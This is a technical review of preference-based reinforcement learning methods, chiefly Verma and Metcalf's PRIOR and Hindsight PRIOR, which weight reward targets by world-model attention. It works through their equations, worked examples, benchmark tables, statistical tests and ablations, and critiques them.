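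The reconstruction prior comes from a small transformer with one attention layer, which predicts the last state of a path from all the states before it. The attention weight on each earlier state becomes its importance weight $w_i$. The extra loss term compares these weights with the rewards:

$$L_r=D_{KL}\big(w\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\hat r)\big)$$

Softmax, which also produces attention weights, turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of shares is from another, and is zero when they are the same. For example, if the importance weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, rewards of −0.92, 0 and −0.51 bring the loss to zero.

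The proxy-labelling prior comes from another transformer, which takes both paths as input and predicts which one the teacher preferred. The gradient of this prediction with respect to a step measures how much a small change to that step would change the prediction. Verma and Metcalf use these gradients as importance scores. In the rejected path, they convert every positive gradient into a number no greater than zero. This is meant to avoid giving extra credit to the ordinary steps of a path that was preferred only because something went wrong in the other one. A second divergence term compares the scores with the rewards across both paths.

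Only the proxy-labelling prior uses the teacher's preferences. The reconstruction prior would produce the same weights if the teacher reversed every choice on the same set of paths.

Both priors can also use symbols instead of raw observations. Verma and Metcalf used eight true-or-false statements, one for each edge and each corner of the grid. These reduce the 64 cells to nine descriptions: one for each corner, one for the rest of each edge, and one for the 36 interior cells. The reward model still takes the raw observations as input. Verma and Metcalf argue that people reason in symbols when they choose, so a prior computed from symbols should assign credit more as a person would.

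### 40 comparisons against 96

Verma and Metcalf counted the reward as recovered if it was negative everywhere, was lower further from the goal, and led the agent to the goal. Their method, PRIOR, recovered it with 40 comparisons of eight-step paths, while PEBBLE needed 96. After 40 comparisons, PEBBLE's reward fell with distance from the goal, but it was positive everywhere, so an agent could collect reward by wandering. With paths of three or five steps, neither method recovered the reward.

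Much of this advantage concerns the sign of the rewards, which the training loss does not determine. Adding the same number to every reward changes the returns of two equally long paths by the same amount, so the predicted preference stays the same. The two prior terms also stay the same, because a shared shift does not affect softmax. Verma and Metcalf do not explain why PRIOR learned negative rewards.

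They suspected that the sign of the reward was causing PEBBLE's difficulty, so they ran another test in which both methods could only output rewards between −1 and 0. Both then found the optimal policy, but PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true reward, with a correlation-based distance of 0.54 against PEBBLE's 0.82. This is better evidence for the priors than the number of comparisons, because it tests whether the priors help to rank the cells. But it is only one figure per method, on one small grid, with a teacher that makes no mistakes.

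The symbols also helped. When PRIOR used raw observations, the agent still reached the goal, but the learned reward resembled the true one less closely. Verma and Metcalf give no figure for the difference. The symbols may have helped because the goal is a corner, which has its own symbolic description, so the choice of symbols would be a strong hint about the task. The experiments don't separate the effects of the reconstruction prior and the proxy-labelling prior, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

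### Reading importance from a world model

Hindsight PRIOR (2024) keeps the attention of a next-state predictor but drops the symbols and the proxy-labelling prior. All its information about state importance therefore comes from a model trained without preference data. It works within PEBBLE's training loop as follows.

1. While the robot explores at the start, an encoder learns to compress each state into a short code, and a transformer learns to predict the next code from the earlier codes and actions.
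2. After this phase the encoder stays fixed. Every 2,000 steps of policy training, the transformer trains again on the replay buffer, the store of everything the robot has recently done.
3. At each update of the reward model, the program feeds every labelled segment into the transformer, one state-action pair at a time.
4. At the end of the segment, when the transformer predicts the state that would come next, the program reads off the attention weights on all the states and actions in the segment.
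5. The program adds the weight on the state and the weight on the action at each step, then averages the result over the transformer's layers.

With $L$ layers, the importance weight of step $t$ is

$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{attn}^{\,l}_{s_t}+\mathrm{attn}^{\,l}_{a_t}\big)$$

The weights in each layer add up to 1, so the averages do too. If two layers give the steps of a three-step segment combined weights of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), then $\alpha$ is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

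Verma and Metcalf adapted a world model that Robine and colleagues built for Atari games. The original also predicts rewards and takes past rewards as input. Hindsight PRIOR is still learning the reward, so its world model uses only states and actions. This removes information about the task. In an attention map that Robine and colleagues plotted for the game Assault, two large rewards received high attention, and the researchers suggest that the model used these rewards as signs that something had happened in the game. Without reward inputs, a goal or a success stands out only if it changes how things move.

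Verma and Metcalf take the plain average over layers, which is also a rough summary. After the first layer, the entry for each step already contains information from earlier steps, so a large weight on step 30 in the eighth layer may reflect something that happened at step 10. The transformer of Robine and colleagues has ten layers, and Verma and Metcalf list no change to that number. For their own plots, Robine and colleagues used attention rollout, which traces weights back through the layers to the original inputs.

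### From weights to reward targets

A large $\alpha_t$ does not mean that a step was good. The attention weights contain no information about value, so Verma and Metcalf use them only to decide how to divide up the return that the reward model already predicts for the segment. The target for each step is its share of that return:

$$r^{\text{target}}_t=\alpha_t\,\hat G(\sigma)$$

The prior loss is the mean squared difference between the $H$ predicted rewards in the segment and their targets, and the full loss adds it to the cross-entropy loss with a weight $\lambda$:

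$$L_{\text{prior}}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\hat G(\sigma)\big)^2,\qquad L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda L_{\text{prior}}$$

Suppose a three-step segment has predicted rewards of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the world model gives the importance weights from the example above.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Importance weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
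| Target | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Reward minus target | −0.62 | −0.10 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Squared difference | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The prior loss is $0.91/3\approx0.30$. If the targets stay fixed during an update, the slope of this loss with respect to the reward of step $t$ is $\frac{2}{H}(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\hat G)$, which is −0.41, −0.07 and 0.48 for the three steps. Training moves each reward against its slope, so the prior raises the first two rewards and lowers the third. The slopes add up to zero because the weights add up to 1. The prior therefore redistributes reward among the steps without directly changing the segment's return, whereas the loss from the labels depends on the return and has the same slope for every step.

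When the two losses are combined, the prior can outweigh the label at some steps. If a person prefers this segment to one with a return of 0, the cross-entropy loss has a slope of −0.35 at every step, so the label alone would raise all three rewards. With $\lambda=5$, the combined slopes are −2.42, −0.69 and 2.05, so the third step's reward falls instead.

Verma and Metcalf set $\lambda$ to 5 for the DeepMind Control Suite and 1,000 for Meta-World, to put the two losses on the same scale. With $\lambda=5$, the weighted prior loss equals the cross-entropy loss on a pair with even odds when rewards typically differ from their targets by 0.37. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the two are equal at a typical difference of 0.026. At that setting, the weighted prior loss for the three-step segment above would be about 300, and the rewards would have to move very close to their targets before the label had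 much influence on how the return was divided.

The prior cannot replace the labels, however. Its loss is zero whenever the rewards are proportional to the attention weights, whether the return is 10, −10 or 0, so even a reward model that outputs zero everywhere has zero loss. This fits Verma and Metcalf's finding that the reward model learned nothing useful when they made $\lambda$ extremely large. They conclude that the targets are not specific to the task.

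Unlike in the Preference Transformer, the weights directly shape the rewards from which the policy learns. The reward model can be an ordinary Markovian network, and the world model is no longer needed once the rewards have been learned. But such a network always gives the same state and action the same reward, so if a grasp is important in one segment and unimportant in another, its reward has to be a compromise between the two.

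The new loss also corrects a bias in the gridworld version, which always required a state with a large weight to have a higher reward than a state with a small weight, even if the large-weight state was where the behaviour went wrong. When a bad segment has a negative return, return redistribution gives that state the largest share of it, and therefore the lowest target.

### All targets in a segment share one sign

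Attention weights are never negative, so every target in a segment has the same sign as the segment's return. If the return is positive, even a bad moment can't have a negative target. In the three-step example, the reward model had given the first step −0.5, perhaps correctly, and the prior pulls that value up towards 0.12. In a segment with a negative return, the prior similarly pulls down the reward for a good moment.

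Suppose a robot arm knocks over a glass and then lifts the cup it was meant to lift. The person still prefers this clip to one in which the arm does nothing, and the reward model predicts a return of 3. If the knock has an importance weight of 0.4, the knock's reward target is 1.2. In another clip, the arm knocks over the glass and stops. The predicted return is −1, so the same weight gives a target of −0.4. If the state and action at the knock are the same in both clips, a Markovian reward model must give the knock the same reward in each. The squared error over the two clips is smallest when that reward is the average of the targets, 0.4, so the prior alone would reward the robot for knocking over the glass.

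The labels can counteract this. When a person prefers a clean lift to a lift with a knock, the cross-entropy loss lowers the reward of the knock. But the prior raises that reward in every successful clip that contains a knock, so the data has to include enough of these comparisons to outweigh it, even though the prior was meant to reduce the need for them.

Gao and colleagues tried the same loss with weights from expert demonstrations, and they suspect that the squared-error term can conflict with the preference loss. The shared sign of the targets within a segment could be one cause, because the labels may require a negative reward for a state that gets a positive target in every segment with a positive return.

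The sign of a return is also partly arbitrary because, as in the gridworld, labels on segments of equal length do not determine where zero lies. Suppose every reward in every segment were lower by 1. The predicted preferences would stay the same, but the rewards in the three-step example would become −1.5, −0.8 and −0.1, and the return would become −2.4. The targets would then be −0.48, −1.20 and −0.72, so the second step, which has the largest weight, would go from the highest target to the lowest. Whether the step with the most attention gets the highest or lowest target in its segment can therefore depend on a shift that the labels do not determine. The problem would not show up in a task whose rewards are all positive, because the targets have the right sign once the reward model's output is positive too.

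This restriction comes from using shares that cannot be negative. RUDDER, a return redistribution method for delayed rewards, avoids it by giving each step the change in a predicted return. If the prediction falls from 7 to 4 when the glass tips over, that step receives −3, even in an episode that ends well.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, respond to the same ambiguity by not dividing the segment's score at all. They argue that the difficulty arises because a reward model learns from whole segments, but the policy then asks it about single steps, for which many different answers fit the same labels. Their policy instead imitates all the actions in a recorded segment, with a weight that grows exponentially with the segment's total score $A(\sigma)$:

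$$\text{weight}(\sigma)=e^{A(\sigma)/\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ controls how strongly the policy favours the better segments. With $\eta=1$, a segment that scores 1 has a weight of 2.72 and one that scores −1 has a weight of 0.37. Taranovic and colleagues report better results than earlier preference-based methods in simulated manipulation and locomotion. They also object that Hindsight PRIOR uses far more data and needs the robot to keep practising during training. However, their approach has a similar weakness with mixed segments. In the clip where the arm knocks over the glass and lifts the cup, the policy imitates the knock as strongly as the lift. Only other segments, in which a better action follows the same state, can correct this error.

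### Why prediction might reveal what a judge notices

Verma and Metcalf base their case for a world model on selective attention. They argue that if people take in only what they need for a judgement, they need a summary of what happened. The states that best summarise a segment are those that best predict what comes later, and a predictive model's attention identifies these states. In a summary for Apple's research website, they describe the world model as a way to approximate selective attention over states.

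The argument is plausible for many manipulation tasks. A cup stays where it is until a gripper closes on it, then moves with the arm. The grasp therefore matters for predicting what happens next, and a person who wants the cup lifted has good reason to watch for it. A collision, a fall or a door handle coming loose can also matter for both prediction and judgement.

To check whether the weights pick out such events, Verma and Metcalf examined a jump from a platform to a rope in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game. The transformer gives weight to earlier states around the point of launch, which they consider a good summary of the manoeuvre. They also report sensible patterns in two Meta-World tasks, opening a window and opening a door. But the transformer may give weight to the launch simply because a single frame of a character in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling,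 so predicting the next frame requires earlier ones. The original world model reduced this need by combining several frames into each observation, a feature that Verma and Metcalf removed.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from evaluation to prediction. What people attend to depends on their purpose. Someone judging whether a cup is lifted carefully will look at different parts of a clip than someone judging whether the arm moves gracefully, yet the world model assigns the same weights in both cases. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge this and do not expect the model's attention to match a person's reward function, since people can have arbitrary preferences that the world model has no information about. They expect it only to match critical events, which they define loosely as the states that are enough to summarise a segment. They also list as a limitation the assumption that states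 important to the world model are important to an arbitrary human, since different people may find different states important. They make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they call importance for prediction a strong proxy for a state's contribution to a preference.

The gridworld paper justified a similar measure differently. In it, Verma and Metcalf defined important states as those the agent visits often, and used attention because they had observed that it correlates with how often states occur together. But the states an agent visits often need not be the informative ones. A robot arm may spend much of its time hovering near its starting position, while a grasp takes only a moment and affects what follows. The 2024 argument holds only if attention favours states like the grasp.

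The computation is also narrower than the argument, because Hindsight PRIOR uses the attention only from the transformer's prediction of the first state after the segment. A grasp at step 10 may have been essential for predicting the lift at step 15, but by step 50 the cup's position is visible in the latest state. The grasp then receives a large weight only if it still helps to predict step 51. In a simulator whose current state and action fully determine the next state, a perfect predictor would not need the earlier steps.

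### A swinging lamp

The assumption can mislead when a moment that helps prediction is irrelevant to the judge. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup to a shelf, and on the way its elbow brushes a hanging lamp, which is still swinging when the clip ends. The recorded state includes the lamp's angle but not its speed, so the current state alone does not show which way the lamp is moving. The moment of contact therefore helps predict where the lamp will be next. The judge cares only whether the cup ends up on the shelf, and prefers this clip to one in which the arm stays still.

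In this example, the importance weights are 0.6 for brushing the lamp, 0.2 for carrying the cup and 0.2 for placing it. One reward model assigns a reward of 1 to placing the cup and 0 to everything else. Another assigns 1 to brushing the lamp and 0 to everything else. Both predict a return of 1 for this clip and 0 for the clip in which the arm stays still, so they fit the label equally well.

| | Brush | Carry | Place | Prior loss |
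|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Target, for a return of 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Reward in the lamp model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Reward in the placement model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

With $\lambda=5$, the prior favours the lamp model by a loss difference of 1.3 for every pair that contains such a clip. The labels favour the placement model only when a pair separates the two models, for example when the person prefers a clip with a placement and no brush to one with a brush and no placement. The cross-entropy loss on that pair is 0.31 for the placement model and 1.31 for the lamp model, a difference of 1.0. One such comparison would therefore not cancel the effect of one misleading clip, even before adding the prior loss on the new pair. Without the prior, that comparison alone would have favoured the right model.

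A moment can also matter to the judge without helping to predict motion. Suppose the arm swings a knife past a person's face without touching anything, and the judge prefers a slower, safer clip for that reason alone. The near miss doesn't change how the arm or the knife moves afterwards, so a model that predicts motion may give it little weight. If the segment's return is negative, most of the negative reward then goes to other steps, and the robot learns to avoid the wrong behaviour.

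In a Meta-World scene, most events that affect later motion also affect the task, because the scene contains little apart from the arm and the object it should move. This is true less often in a kitchen, where people, pets and swinging lamps can move in ways that have nothing to do with the task.

### Where the attention falls in practice

A world model's attention can favour recent steps as well as important events. In the Assault example, Robine and colleagues found much of the weight on the current action and the last three states, with some on earlier states. Because Hindsight PRIOR reads its weights at the end of the segment, the same tendency would give the last few steps large targets regardless of what happened in them. A grasp would receive a large share of the return if the clip ended just after it, but a small share if the clip continued for another 40 steps. The reward model has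 to fit all such clips with one reward for the grasp, so some of this effect averages out over the data.

Other examples show that the weights do respond to events. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the world model gave more attention than usual to past states when a car hit the player and knocked it back. The average attention pattern also differed from game to game. Robine and colleagues got lower scores when they shortened the history from 16 steps to 4, so the model was using the older steps.

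De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025) are more sceptical in *Learning to Focus*, arguing that the standard attention in transformer world models spreads its weight evenly over past steps instead of emphasising the few that matter for control. A language model can learn what is relevant from vast amounts of text, but a robot's or a game player's experience is short and mostly uneventful. They added a learned bell-shaped curve to each attention operation to favour steps a certain distance back, and tested it in UniZero, an agent that plans with a transformer world model. Over 26 Atari games, the agent's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.23, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, with improvements in 19 of the games.

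This is indirect evidence about the attention weights, because a higher game score does not show how even the weights were before. UniZero was also much weaker than the world model that Verma and Metcalf adapted, which scored 0.96 on the same benchmark, and a better-trained model may have more selective attention. The concern still matters for Hindsight PRIOR, because completely even weights would make every target equal to the segment's average reward. In the three-step example, the targets would all be 0.2, and the prior would flatten the differences between steps instead of picking out the decisive one. Verma and Metcalf tested even weights as a control, and their policies learned faster with the attention weights, so the attention must contain some useful information.

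## Hindsight PRIOR in experiments: learning speed, ablations and mislabelled comparisons

Verma and Metcalf ran the comparison with even weights as part of a series of experiments testing whether Hindsight PRIOR learns faster than earlier methods, and why. They used six Meta-World tasks for a robot arm and three DeepMind Control tasks, in which a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot learn to walk or run. The reward model, the policy and the world model all received the simulator's state variables, not camera images. Scripted teachers provided every label, and the clips lasted 50 steps.

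The four baselines were PEBBLE and three extensions of it from 2022. SURF adds its own predicted labels for clips that the teacher has not judged. RUNE steers exploration towards behaviour the reward model is uncertain about. MRN also uses how well the policy's value estimates fit the labels. On each task, all five methods received the same number of labels and ran with five random seeds. Label budgets ranged from 100 to 1,000 in the DeepMind Control Suite and from 400 to 10,000 in Meta-World.

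None of these baselines estimates which moments of a clip mattered. Verma and Metcalf note that nobody had extended the Preference Transformer to a robot that keeps practising during training, and they did not include it in their comparison. Their results therefore can't show whether attention from a world model works better than attention learned from the labels.

### Scores that reward fast learning

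Each score compares a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC) trained on the true reward, and averages the comparison over the whole of training:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{performance with the learned reward at } t}{\text{performance of SAC with the true reward at } t}$$

Performance means return in the DeepMind Control Suite and success rate in Meta-World. Suppose SAC has a success rate of 1 at each of four checkpoints. A policy with success rates of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 scores 0.625, and one with 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.875, although both end with the same success rate. A score of 0.66 therefore does not mean the robot fails a third of the time.

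| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RUNE | SURF | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window open | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Door open | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Drawer open | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Sweep into | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Button press | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Door unlock | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| **Meta-World mean** | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
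| Walker walk | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Cheetah run | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped walk | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| **DeepMind Control mean** | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Hindsight PRIOR had the best score in all six Meta-World tasks, though the margin was small in some, such as button press. In the DeepMind Control Suite, it came first only in cheetah run. SURF led in walker walk, 0.66 to 0.60, and PEBBLE led in quadruped walk by 0.01. Verma and Metcalf write that their method matches or exceeds the baselines on every task, which does not fit the walker score.

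The abstract reports gains of 20% in Meta-World and 15% in the DeepMind Control Suite. These are margins over the average of the four baselines, which is 0.550 in Meta-World and 0.513 in the Control Suite. The margins over the strongest baseline are 18% and 7%. The 7% margin depends entirely on cheetah run, because SURF has a higher average than Hindsight PRIOR on the other two tasks (0.65 to 0.625).

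### Eight pairs, nine pairs

Verma and Metcalf call all these gains statistically significant, based on paired t-tests. Such a test takes the difference between two methods in each pair of results and calculates the p-value, the probability of an average difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. The p-value depends on a statistic called $t$ and on the number of pairs. For Hindsight PRIOR against PEBBLE in Meta-World, the paper gives $t=3.92$ (ignoring the sign) and $p=0.006$. These values are consistent with eight pairs, whereas six pairs, one per task, would give $p=0.011$.

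The DeepMind Control figures also imply nine pairs, although there were only three tasks. Counting every run separately wouldn't match either, since it would give 30 and 15 pairs. Verma and Metcalf do not explain what they paired.

Running the same test on the task scores in the table above gives a different picture for the two collections.

| Hindsight PRIOR compared with | Meta-World, published p | Meta-World, p from six task scores | DeepMind Control, published p | DeepMind Control, p from three task scores |
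|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| SURF | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.64 |
| RUNE | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00006 | 0.06 |
| MRN | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.19 |

Hindsight PRIOR's advantage in Meta-World is statistically significant against all four baselines. In the DeepMind Control Suite, none of the differences reaches the usual 0.05 threshold. With three tasks, a difference must be large and very consistent to be significant, so these results don't show that the method failed there.

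The paper also prints a variance next to each mean, for example 0.018 for PEBBLE in the DeepMind Control Suite. These variances match the spread between the tasks in the table, so they don't measure how much the five runs on a task differed. The paper shows the variation between runs only as shaded bands around the learning curves.

### Fewer labels, or less practice?

Verma and Metcalf report that Hindsight PRIOR reached an 80% success rate in Meta-World with as little as half the feedback. They infer this from the learning curves. The teacher labels a new batch of clips at fixed intervals during training, so a method that reaches a given level of performance earlier has used fewer labels. In walker walk, for instance, the teacher had given 10 labels by step 30,000 and 20 by step 50,000.

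This reasoning works only while labels are still arriving. One Meta-World schedule provides 10 labels every 5,000 steps and reaches its limit of 400 after about 200,000 steps. If a method pulls ahead after that, it saves practice time but no labels. Another schedule provides 4,000 labels in batches of 20 and lasts about a million steps. In door open, Hindsight PRIOR reached full success after about 350,000 steps, and the baselines took about 550,000. On the longer schedule, Hindsight PRIOR would therefore have used about 1,400 labels instead of 2,200. On the shorter one, all the methods would have used 400.

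A more direct test of feedback efficiency would train each method with several label budgets, such as 100, 200 and 400, and compare the final policies. Verma and Metcalf used only one budget per task. There is also some evidence of a benefit beyond speed, since the robot's final success rate on the window open task was 100% with Hindsight PRIOR and 80% with a baseline.

### Even weights as a control

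Hindsight PRIOR adds a second loss to PEBBLE, and any extra loss that restrains the reward model might help when labels are scarce. To check this, Verma and Metcalf replaced the attention weights with $1/H$ for every step. The prior loss then becomes

$$L_{\text{even}}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\hat r_t-\frac{\hat G(\sigma)}{H}\right)^2$$

which is the variance of the predicted rewards within the segment. This version discourages spikes in the reward but has no information about which steps matter. It performed about as well as PEBBLE, and slightly better in some cases, while the attention weights gave faster learning. So the improvement does not come merely from splitting the return or from smoothing the rewards.

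The control doesn't show why the attention weights help. They could emphasize decisive events, as intended, or simply the end of each clip, a pattern Robine and colleagues saw in one of their own examples. Meta-World's written rewards usually rise as the arm gets closer to finishing the task, so weights that grow steadily over time would resemble the true reward in many clips without depending on any event.

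Two further controls could separate these explanations. One would use weights that rise with time identically in every clip. The other would shuffle each clip's attention weights among its steps, which keeps them just as uneven but breaks their link to what happened at each step. If either control worked as well as the original weights, the case for event detection would be much weaker.

### Knowledge of motion without importance weights

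A world model contains knowledge of how the robot and its surroundings move. Perhaps any method that brings such knowledge into the reward model would help as much. Verma and Metcalf tested this with a loss based on bisimulation, the idea that two states are alike if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar next states. For two states $i$ and $j$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{bisim}}=\big(\|z_i-z_j\|-|\hat r_i-\hat r_j|-\gamma\|z'_i-z'_j\|\big)^2$$

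Here $z$ is the reward network's internal description of a state, taken from its second-to-last layer, $z'$ is its prediction of the next description, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. If two states have rewards that differ by 0.2 and predicted next descriptions that are 0.5 apart, then with $\gamma=0.9$ their current descriptions should be $0.2+0.9\times0.5=0.65$ apart. If the current descriptions are 1 apart, the loss is $0.35^2\approx0.12$ and training moves them closer together.

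The bisimulation loss improved only marginally on PEBBLE, and Hindsight PRIOR still learned faster. This makes it less likely that Hindsight PRIOR's benefit comes just from exposing the reward model to dynamics, although the bisimulation loss is only one way of doing so. The two methods also differ in more than their use of importance, because Hindsight PRIOR gives the reward at every step a specific target, while the bisimulation loss only shapes how the network represents states.

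### A variant that does not always sharpen

Verma and Metcalf also tried to make the weights more uneven, in case the raw attention was too close to uniform. They rescaled the weights of each segment to run from 0 to 1 and applied a softmax:

$$\hat\alpha_t=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\alpha_t-\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}\right)$$

The policies learned about as well as before, and the researchers concluded that the method does not need a safeguard against uniform weights.

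The formula increases the contrast between weights, as intended, only if the largest was originally less than $e\approx2.72$ times the smallest. Rescaling always sets the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, so the softmax makes the largest weight exactly $e$ times the smallest. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, where the original ratio is 2.5, become 0.20, 0.53 and 0.27, which is slightly sharper. But if one step in a 50-step segment has a weight of 0.30 and the other 49 have 0.014 each, the formula lowers the peak to 0.053 and raises the others to 0.019.

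The paper does not report an average or typical ratio between the largest and smallest raw weights, so it is unclear whether the experiment tested sharper or flatter weights than the world model's own. If the world model's attention was nearly even, the experiment tested sharper weights and found no benefit. If the attention had strong peaks, it tested flatter weights and found no harm, which would be more surprising because it would suggest that the size of the peaks hardly matters.

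### Longer clips and the addition of SURF

Longer segments give a human judge more context, but they also divide the world model's attention among more steps. The average weight falls from 0.02 in a 50-step segment to 0.005 in a 200-step segment. Verma and Metcalf lengthened the segments from 50 to 200 steps and found that Hindsight PRIOR's performance stayed consistent, as did PEBBLE's. The world model can therefore still produce usable weights at four times the original length. The teacher was a program, so the test could not measure whether people would give better labels for longer segments.

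SURF addresses the shortage of labels by generating more of them, while Hindsight PRIOR extracts more information from each label. Combining the two led to better learning than PEBBLE or SURF, but no better than Hindsight PRIOR alone. This may be because SURF's extra labels come from the reward model's own predictions, so they may add little once the prior has improved those predictions.

### When some of the labels are wrong

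People sometimes pick the wrong clip by accident. Verma and Metcalf imitated this with a scripted teacher that reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of its choices in the window-opening task. Hindsight PRIOR outperformed PEBBLE at every error rate. With 20% of its labels wrong, it did better than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

Random reversals weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Suppose one clip is clearly better than another, and many similar pairs have labels of which a share $\varepsilon$ is wrong. The Bradley-Terry model then fits best when it gives the better clip a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, which corresponds to a lead in return of

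$$\hat G(A)-\hat G(B)=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The lead is 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 1.4 at 20% and 0.4 at 40%. With few labels, a flexible reward model can also fit individual wrong labels by giving odd rewards to particular steps. A prior that ties the rewards to a fixed pattern makes this harder, which may explain the robustness.

If so, uniform weights might also protect against errors, since they restrain the rewards too. Verma and Metcalf compared only Hindsight PRIOR and PEBBLE with wrong labels, so the experiment can't show whether the attention causes the robustness. The choice of window open also favours Hindsight PRIOR. Of the six Meta-World tasks, it had the largest relative gain over PEBBLE with correct labels (0.55 to 0.40), so Hindsight PRIOR's score could fall considerably because of errors and still be higher than PEBBLE's. In button press, where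 the scores were 0.69 and 0.65, a much smaller fall would erase the lead.

Other experiments suggest that labelling errors can do far more damage. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which adds learned rewards to a rough reward written in advance, the MRN baseline succeeded in 16.0% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong and 2.3% when 15% were wrong. MRN is a different method, so these figures do not contradict the results for Hindsight PRIOR, but they suggest that a single task is weak evidence for a general claim about robustness.

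The pattern of errors matters too. A teacher that reverses labels at random is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. *PB$^2$* (2025), which trains several policies at once to find more varied clips, instead uses a teacher that answers at random only when the two clips have similar returns. This is probably closer to how people make mistakes, but it is also an easier test, because misordering two nearly equal clips does little harm to the reward model.

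### Importance without preferences

When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the labels had practically no influence, the robot learned nothing useful. An example shows why this was almost unavoidable. Suppose an untrained reward model gives a successful clip a return of 0.3 and a failed clip a return of 0.5, and both clips have importance weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The targets are then 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09 in the successful clip and 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15 in the failed one. If the rewards move to these targets, the returns remain 0.3 and 0.5, so the failed clip still scores higher and the prior loss does not correct this.

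The policy's failure to improve without labels makes it unlikely that the world model passes hidden information about the task to the robot. But it is not evidence about whether the weights identify the right moments. Even perfect weights would have failed in the same way, because they can mark a grasp as decisive without showing whether the clip was a success. One could test whether the weights alone carry a useful signal by rewarding the robot directly for reaching states with high attention.

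### The jump in Montezuma's Revenge

The most detailed picture of the weights is the attention map of the jump in Montezuma's Revenge, a manoeuvre Verma and Metcalf chose in advance. The map has one row per transformer layer, and time runs from the oldest step on the left to the present on the right. Blue cells show attention to past states, and red cells show attention to past actions. Some of the attention falls around the point of launch.

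Choosing the manoeuvre first is better than searching for an impressive example afterwards, because the researchers already knew which moment they would consider important. But they examined only one jump and judged the match by eye. They report a significant overlap in Atari and Meta-World between the states that matter for prediction and those that matter for the task, but give no number. A simple measure would be to mark the launch in many jumps and calculate how much attention weight falls within two frames of it. In a 50-frame clip, those five frames would receive 10% of the weight if attention were even.

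The map also shows the layers separately, but the method averages them, so a clear peak in one layer can disappear from the final weights. The example involves no preferences, either. Verma and Metcalf did not train a reward model on Montezuma's Revenge or ask anyone to compare two jumps, so the map can only show that attention falls on a moment that seems important to them.

### Is attention a strong proxy?

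Verma and Metcalf claim that a state's importance for prediction is a strong proxy for its contribution to a preference. Their experiments would have let them test this directly. Each step's contribution to a scripted teacher's choice is known exactly, because it is the true reward of that step. One could correlate this reward with the step's attention weight across thousands of clips.

The paper contains no such comparison. In it, recovering more reward means that the policy collected more of the true reward, not that the learned reward was closer to the true one. The earlier gridworld study measured the distance between the two rewards, but only on one small grid. Better policies are indirect evidence for the proxy, because a reward model can improve for several reasons, including the smoothing and timing effects described above. The advantage over even weights supports the weaker conclusion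 that attention is more useful than treating all steps alike.

The evidence is weaker still for human preferences. Every label in the experiments came from a program that uses the written reward. Kim and colleagues found that people often disagree with such programs and that the ranking of reward models can change depending on who or what provides the labels. A person might reject a clip because the arm jerked near the window, even though the jerk barely affects the written reward. The experiments can't show whether the world model's attention would help with that judgement or put the blame on other states. Verma and Metcalf leave it to future work to compare this attention with what people focus on when they choose.

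### Later comparisons leave the method out

Independent retests of Hindsight PRIOR are hard to find. Later papers on robots that practise during training have often kept to the older baselines. *PB$^2$* compares its method with PEBBLE, RUNE and two newer methods, QPA and RIME, on DeepMind Control tasks. *Residual Reward Models* builds on PEBBLE, SURF and MRN. *PRIMT* (2025), which gets feedback and additional clips from large pretrained models, builds all the methods it compares on PEBBLE. Hindsight PRIOR is also an addition to PEBBLE, so researchers could test it in the same set-ups with few other changes.

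A retest on Meta-World would need some care. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, warns that earlier papers used two sets of written rewards with different scales, so their results cannot be compared. A scripted teacher labels clips using the reward, so the choice of reward could also change which clips it prefers. The five methods in the Hindsight PRIOR experiments used the same rewards and can still be compared with each other, but their scores, such as 0.66, cannot be compared with those in other papers. *Meta-World+* uses ten seeds instead of five and reports the average of the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of a single lucky or failed run.

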